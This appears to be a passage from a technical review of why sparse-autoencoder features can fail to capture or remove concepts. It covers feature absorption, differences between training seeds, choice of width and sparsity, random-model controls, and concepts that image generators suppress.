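When removing a feature doesn't remove its concept, the cause may be the selection method, the autoencoder or the generative model. Reconstruction error looks normal in most of these failures, and a selection method returns a highest-scoring feature even when no good one exists. Researchers therefore have to check for each failure separately.

### A general feature that stays off

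Feature absorption occurs when a general feature stays off because a more specific feature's decoder direction already includes it. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for "animal" and another for "dog". Every dog is an animal, so both should be on for a dog. But the autoencoder can add the "animal" direction to the "dog" feature's decoder direction and leave the "animal" feature off. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the combined feature has a lower L1 penalty. If the two original directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for a dog falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. Anyone inspecting the "animal" feature would see cats, horses and birds, with no sign that dogs are missing, and switching it off would not remove dogs.

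In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues produced the effect in a simulation with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when the second concept occurred only with the first, the first feature turned off whenever the second was on, and the second feature's decoder direction became the sum of both concepts' directions.

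The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letter of a word as the concept. One feature was active on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A feature for "short" was active instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it added roughly the same amount of "starts with S". Switching off the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Once the researchers removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had much effect, so the effect came from the absorbed part.

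Feature splitting is easier to handle than absorption. In another autoencoder, "starts with L" was split into one feature for capital L and one for lowercase l, and a researcher can select both. Absorbed cases may be scattered over features for individual words, whose descriptions don't mention the first letter.

A comparison with a linear probe trained on labelled examples can reveal both problems. Chanin and colleagues add features to a sparse probe one at a time and count a split when an added feature raises the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. They then collect the examples that the linear probe gets right but on which none of the selected features is active. If the concept is animals and nearly all the missed examples are dogs, absorption is a likely explanation, and switching off the features active on those dogs can confirm it. They found absorption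 this way in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

Some concepts need several features. Zhang and colleagues prove that one feature of a ReLU autoencoder can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates the concept's examples from all others. If other examples surround the concept, several features that must all be active can enclose it, each providing one flat boundary. But if some wolves lie between different breeds of dog, no such combination can isolate dogs, however wide the autoencoder is.

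Matryoshka autoencoders are the best-known remedy for absorption. Training requires the first 1,000 features, for example, to reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 4,000, and so on. If "animal" is in the first group and "dog" is not, the first group can reconstruct dogs well only by turning "animal" on. But two features in the same group can still absorb one another. Matryoshka training improved object removal in Kim and colleagues' tests, but it didn't stop features from turning off in Bolik and colleagues' experiments with adjectives.

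### Different features from each training run

Suppose an autoencoder has room for one more feature, and harps and unicycles are equally rare in the training images. A feature for either would reduce the error by the same amount, so the random starting weights may determine which one the autoencoder learns. A search for "harp" could then succeed in one training run and fail in another.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how many features autoencoders share when they are trained on the same activations in the same order and only the random seed differs. Feature numbering is arbitrary in each run, so they matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one, choosing the pairs with the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a feature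 as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in an average one appeared in none of the other eight.

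Many of these unshared features are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865 out of 1). Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. So if a search finds no feature for a concept in one run, another run might still have one. However, two runs can divide the same concept into features differently, so the share of concepts that appear in both may be higher than the 42% of features they share.

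The most direct check is to train a second autoencoder with a new seed and repeat the whole search. The two selected sets of features should be active on the same images and remove the concept about equally well. In Paulo and Belrose's tests, longer training increased the overlap between features learned from different seeds, while more features or a larger k reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more consistent than those with TopK.

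Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, make the features more consistent by restricting where decoder directions can point. They first group the training activations into 32,000 clusters with centres c_j. Each decoder direction is then

d_i = Σ_j w_ij c_j + Λ_i,

where the weights w_ij are non-negative and add up to 1, and Λ_i is a small correction. An ordinary decoder direction can point anywhere, but these have to stay close to averages of real activations. The table gives results for the image model DINOv2. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched directions from different runs.

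| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| archetypal, with correction | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Stability improves greatly, and reconstruction is almost as good. But in the published pseudocode, each decoder direction starts at a cluster centre. If the runs used the same centres, they had the same starting point, which could explain part of the agreement between them.

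A stable feature can still be wrong, so testing against known concepts is more informative than checking stability. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and measured how accurately the best single feature for each object detected it. On DINOv2, the archetypal autoencoder reached 94% accuracy and TopK reached 81%. The TopK result is weaker than it looks, because with 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time. These tests all used models that recognise images, and it is unclear whether the method helps as much on a generator's activations.

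### The wrong number of features

Choosing an autoencoder's width involves a trade-off between missing concepts and merging them. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates both problems in eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 768 to 98,304 features.

Inserting features from a wider autoencoder into a narrower one can show which concepts the narrower one is missing. If the reconstruction error falls, the feature adds new information. If it rises, the narrower autoencoder already represented that information, which is now counted twice. In one study, the features that added information tended to have a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the narrower autoencoder. By that threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest autoencoder were missing from the smallest. One of them responded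 to the phrase "make sure". The smallest autoencoder's error was 3.29 on text where that feature was active, compared with 2.70 elsewhere.

Wider autoencoders tend to merge concepts, because they can represent a blue square with one active feature for "blue square" instead of two for "blue" and "square". A search for "blue" might then find a different feature for each shape, none of which covers all blue shapes.

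To check for merging in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide sparse autoencoder. The second autoencoder approximated each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts probably don't fully account for many of the features.

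Leask and colleagues conclude that no single autoencoder width is right for every task and recommend trying several. If a concept has one feature at one width and several partial ones at another, the number of features selected for it depends as much on the autoencoder as on the model.

### The wrong number of active features

The number of active features, k, can cause similar errors. Suppose the model represents "pet", "dog" and "cat" as three directions at right angles, and every dog or cat is also a pet. With k = 2, an autoencoder can learn the three directions separately. With k = 1, it does best by learning one feature for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat". The decoder directions of these two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the model's directions have a cosine similarity of 0.

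*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines this problem. According to the summary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), a wrong k makes the decoder directions correlated, so researchers can tune k by looking for directions that are closer to perpendicular. Labelled examples can also help show whether k is wrong. In Chanin and colleagues' experiments with first letters, autoencoders with few active features tended to have high precision and low recall, while those with many tended to have low precision and high recall.

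A sparse autoencoder may fail to recover the true features even with the right width and sparsity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, of which 20 were active on average. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones.

When all the concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and Matryoshka and a fourth type, JumpReLU, did similarly badly. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common concepts. Explained variance was about 71% for all four, so it didn't show how many directions each had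 missed. Adding more examples of a rare concept to the training data is therefore worth trying before concluding that the model doesn't represent it.

### A criterion for features that persist

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic about finding one correct set of features. Their theory assumes that a model builds each activation vector from a few members of a fixed list of directions, which they call atoms. They prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder with the right sparsity recovers the most common atoms first and adds rarer ones as it gets wider. With m features, it recovers atom i if

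p_i ≥ C · T(m).

Here p_i is the share of inputs that contain atom i, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. The proof doesn't give a value for C, so nobody can use the formula to calculate which features of a given autoencoder are atoms.

It does suggest checking whether a feature reappears in every wider autoencoder, as a feature for a real atom should. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature autoencoder had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five wider ones. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The main directions of variation in the same collections, found with principal component analysis, mostly had no match, and no more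 than 15% were ever shared.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return in a wide enough autoencoder. The table shows the share of words with each two-letter beginning that activated the best "starts with a" feature in one of the two models.

| Features | k | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
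| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed most of the general one. At the largest width, the general feature was again active on nearly all the words, and the specific features existed alongside it. But k was also four times as large there. When Peng and colleagues used the same k for the narrower autoencoders, the dip at the middle width disappeared, so too small a k may have caused most of the splitting. This result contrasts with Chanin and colleagues' finding that wider autoencoders have more absorption, and suggests that width and k need to increase together.

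Peng and colleagues' results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's, because common features can be stable while many rare ones change from run to run. The results are weaker evidence that features for rare concepts, such as a little-known artist's style, are stable. Peng and colleagues also tested only embedding models, which produce one vector per text and generate nothing. A feature that persists across autoencoders could reflect a pattern in the data that a generator never uses to produce its output.

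### Convincing features from an untrained model

A feature may have a clear description even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained autoencoders on their activations. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. In many cases, especially with larger models, the predictions scored similarly for trained and random models.

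This is possible because the text itself has structure. A model with random weights still turns the word "dog" into the same initial vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a "dog" feature that is easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell to about the level of guessing.

The features did differ in how many words they responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to more words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of chess models, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. The problem is therefore with the description scores, which rate simple features as highly as complex ones.

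The matching control for an image generator would randomise the U-Net, keep the text encoder, and repeat the selection on the same prompts. The text encoder would still send different vectors for "dog" and "cat", so even this U-Net might yield a "dog" feature with a high SAeUron score. That score would mostly reflect the difference between the prompts. The control can't include a removal test, because a random U-Net can't generate a dog to remove.

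Removal tests need a control in which the model is intact and parts of the autoencoder are random. Korznikov and colleagues trained such autoencoders on language models, fixing either the encoder weights or the decoder directions at random values, or allowing the decoder directions to move only slightly. These are the scores they highlight:

| Test | Fully trained | With random parts |
|---|---|---|
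| explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| editing facts through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Full training made little difference, even for editing. But the partly random versions can still learn a lot. When the decoder directions are random, the encoder can still learn when to use each one. In another version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length is new, which in a space with thousands of dimensions is enough for it to point noticeably towards a concept. The comparison shows that doing well on these tests isn't enough to validate a set of features, but it doesn't show that the trained features are no better than random ones.

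### Concepts the generator doesn't produce

The search can fail because of the generator even when the autoencoder works. If an image model never generates bird feeders, its activations may contain no usable direction for them. Comparing generated images with real ones using a separate image-recognition model can reveal such omissions.

Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, took 10,000 captioned images from the web collection LAION-5B and had four generators produce new images from the same captions. They passed all the images through DINOv2 and an archetypal autoencoder with 32,000 features. For each feature, they calculated

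δ = σ(average activation on generated images − average activation on real images),

where σ is the same function as in SAEmnesia's loss. If the averages are equal, δ is 0.5. They called a concept suppressed if δ was below 0.1 and exaggerated if it was above 0.9. For example, a feature with an average of 3 on real images and 0.5 on generated ones has a δ of 0.08, so its concept is suppressed.

All four generators suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, with a longer tail on the suppressed side. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included wood textures, palm trees and dark shadows under animals. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had similar patterns (a correlation of 0.82), but Stable Diffusion 1.5's correlations with PixArt and Kandinsky were below 0.5. For instance, only Kandinsky failed to draw pans. The discrepancies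 tended to be larger for concepts rare in the real images.

The measure depends on how large the activations are. A δ of 0.1 requires the average to fall by about 2.2. Taken literally, the formula would flag a concept found in 1% of the real images only if its activation in those images averaged at least 220. A rare concept could therefore disappear completely without crossing the threshold.

A low δ also doesn't prove that the generator can't draw the concept. Web captions often leave out things visible in the picture, and a generator can't be expected to add a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention. Before searching a generator for a concept, it makes sense to name the concept in a range of prompts and check the images. If the concept never appears, a removal test on that generator would be meaningless.

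### Known and unknown concepts

Bohacek and colleagues took a list of candidates from the autoencoder and looked for those that differed, without choosing bird feeders in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is what autoencoders are good for. They point out that the main negative results, including AxBench, come from tasks where researchers already know the concept they want to detect or use to steer a model. The positive results they list come from discovery, such as generating hypotheses from data and working out how a language model reaches its answers.

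We would expect this pattern because researchers who know the concept can collect labelled examples and fit a direction to them, without relying on an autoencoder to have learned the right feature. If they don't know what to look for, they have no labels, so a list of thousands of candidate features is valuable even if many are flawed.

The argument is less convincing as a general rule for image generators. Artistic styles in UnlearnCanvas are known concepts, and Cywiński and Deja removed them with very little damage to anything else. In language models, Jørgensen and Hansen also got good steering results for some known topics by choosing features more carefully, so poor results on known concepts may partly reflect poor feature selection.

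Discovery is also more vulnerable to the failures described above. When the concept is known, researchers can use labelled examples to check whether a feature fails to activate for dogs, or whether the autoencoder has no suitable feature. Without labels, they can't make these checks, and a different seed might have produced a different list of features. An appealing description is weak evidence, since features from random models can have one. Researchers can test a discovered concept properly only once they can name it and collect labelled examples of it.
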